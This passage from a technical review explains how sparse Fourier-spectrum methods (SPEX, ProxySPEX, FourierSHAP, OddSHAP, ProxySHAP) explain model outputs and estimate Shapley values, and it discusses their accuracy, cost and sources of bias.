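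One case study used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Llama gave the right answer only 11.8 per cent of the time. According to SPEX, many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent. This improvement is better evidence for the explanation than a high R², because it comes from a test on an almost intact text.

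### Fitting decision trees first

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold at equal faithfulness on review classification and image captioning. The method relies on a pattern in the spectra that SPEX had found. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80 per cent of the sets formed by removing one of its words.

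Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn such nested interactions well. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random masks and then computes the trees' spectrum exactly. At a split on xᵢ, a tree equals

½(1 + xᵢ) × left branch + ½(1 − xᵢ) × right branch

so the spectra of the two branches give the spectrum of the whole tree. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and can refit them to the recorded outputs by regression. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

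Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They allowed between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for n = 100. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a lasso with one weight per feature. SPEX matched the lasso only at the upper end of this range of calls.

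ProxySPEX works less well when the interactions are not nested. Its trees performed worse in a simulation with ten random parities of degree five and no lower-degree terms. Networks with a Fourier penalty can learn isolated high-degree terms that ordinary networks miss, so such a network could have a sparser spectrum and still be harder to describe with ProxySPEX.

The features can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model and recorded its accuracy on history questions. Using the resulting Fourier spectrum to choose which heads to keep preserved more accuracy on other questions than using the lasso. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the spectrum's energy in deeper layers.

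### Shapley values from a sparse spectrum

Two hundred terms are few compared with 2ⁿ but still a lot to read, and both papers name the difficulty of interpreting interactions as a limitation. Many users prefer one score per feature, most often the Shapley value. Start with every feature masked and restore them one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it returns. Computing it directly takes all 2ⁿ masks, but a sparse spectrum gives it as a short sum:

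Shapley value of i = 2 Σ f̂(S)/|S|, over all S that contain i and have an odd number of members

Restoring every feature changes a parity of odd size from −1 to +1, and by symmetry its members share this change of 2 equally. A parity of even size starts and ends at +1, so its members get nothing. In the example with the score x₁x₂, "never" and "fails" therefore both have a Shapley value of zero, and the shorter explanation omits their interaction, although masking either one alone reverses the score.

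*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) applies this idea to the spectrum of a whole model with binary inputs. Its method, FourierSHAP, computes a sparse spectrum once and reuses it for every input. It fills in missing features from a set of background examples. For an input x, a background example z and a parity on S, let m be the number of bits in S on which x and z differ. Each of these bits has a SHAP value of 2χ_S(x)/m if m is odd and zero if m is even. FourierSHAP then sums over the k terms and averages over the background examples, which takes on the order of nk operations per background example.

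The tests used four datasets that also appear in the work on HashWH. The models were neural networks for the 13-site protein and the 40-bit graphics-processor data, and tree ensembles for GB1 and avGFP. On the graphics-processor data, explaining 100 inputs with 100 background examples took 14 milliseconds, not counting the one-time step of finding the spectrum. KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, took 35 seconds. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* describes a similar one-time transform for models of guide RNA efficacy, DNA repair and protein fitness.

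FourierSHAP did much worse in a later benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026). With about 100 calls per feature, it had the worst average rank of 11 methods across eight tasks. The benchmark gave each method a fixed number of calls for one set of Shapley values, so FourierSHAP could not benefit from reusing a spectrum across many inputs.

### Errors that more model calls do not remove

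Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a sparse approximation can stay biased even with unlimited calls to the model, because the model's true spectrum is rarely exactly sparse. Their method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX only to choose important terms of odd degree. It then fits those terms by a weighted regression that gives the exact Shapley values once its data include every mask. OddSHAP had the best average rank in the benchmark, 1.5.

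Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct the error instead. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits trees, computes their interactions exactly, and then estimates the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX. But the correction is noisy. For interactions of up to k features out of n, the bound on its variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls to the model. With 100 features and three-way interactions, keeping this bound small would require far more than 10,000 calls. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

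Errors near the original input can also be large even when R² on random masks is high. A random mask removes about half the features. For a text of 1,000 words, 99.7 per cent of masks keep between about 450 and 550 words, so R² mostly measures the fit on heavily masked text. Suppose one part of the output is the AND of ten words, which is 1 if all ten are present and 0 otherwise. Its energy under random masks is 1/1,024. If the rest of the output has variance 1, leaving out the AND lowers R² by only about 0.001. But masking any one of the ten words in the intact text changes the AND by 1, and the AND contributes 0.1 to each word's Shapley value.

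A removal test partly fills this gap. Butler and colleagues used each approximation to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them from the full input. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those the lasso chose.

If bits are written as 0 and 1, the AND is a single term, the product of the bits. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses this kind of description and argues that a small number of AND and OR interactions can approximate a trained network's outputs on all masks. Kang and colleagues prefer to fit parities first and convert them afterwards, because noise grows in the AND basis. The conversion multiplies a degree-five Fourier coefficient, and any error in it, by 32.

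The choice of mask affects the spectrum too. Kang and colleagues replaced words with an "unknown" token and blurred image patches, and a different replacement could give different coefficients for the same model. Filling in features from background data, as FourierSHAP does, can create combinations that never occur in reality. Drawing only realistic combinations avoids this, but then a feature the model ignores can get a non-zero score because it correlates with one the model uses.

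### Extraction compared with a penalty

Extraction suits a model that already exists and predicts well. It needs no retraining and no access to the weights, so Kang and colleagues could also apply SPEX to the closed model GPT-4o mini. But extraction cannot correct what the model has learned. In the *E. coli* experiment, the ordinary network had learned false interactions that the penalty removed, and even a perfect extraction from that network would have listed them. The penalty therefore has an advantage over extraction when labels are scarce and the goal is to learn about the protein rather than the network.

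A penalty could also make extraction more accurate. If a function has spectral L1 norm L and we keep its k largest terms, the omitted energy is at most L²/(4k). For a function with variance 1 and k = 200, this limit is 0.045 for L = 6 and 0.011 for L = 3. However, accuracy improves only if the penalty makes the spectrum more concentrated. If it only multiplies every coefficient by 0.8, the omitted energy and the variance fall by the same factor, so R² stays the same.

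For binary inputs, the benefit carries over to explanations of single inputs. If masking a bit sets it to a fixed baseline value, the masked outputs are values of the same function on a subset of its inputs. Some parities become identical on that subset and their coefficients add up, as in HashWH's buckets, so the masked function's norm is never larger than the whole function's. The argument doesn't extend to a language model whose masks use a special token, unless the penalty covers inputs with that token. One could apply HashWH to random masks of each training text, but even with 128 buckets this would take 128 extra model runs per text and step.

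The papers on SPEX, ProxySPEX and FourierSHAP do not test whether a penalised network is easier to approximate. Gorji and colleagues had introduced HashWH a year before FourierSHAP and used the same datasets, but they trained the FourierSHAP networks on the ordinary squared error. Researchers could test this by training the same network with and without HashWH, choosing pairs with similar prediction errors, and running the same extraction method on each network with the same number of calls. On the 13-site protein, the exact spectra would also show whether any difference came from the networks or from the extraction method.
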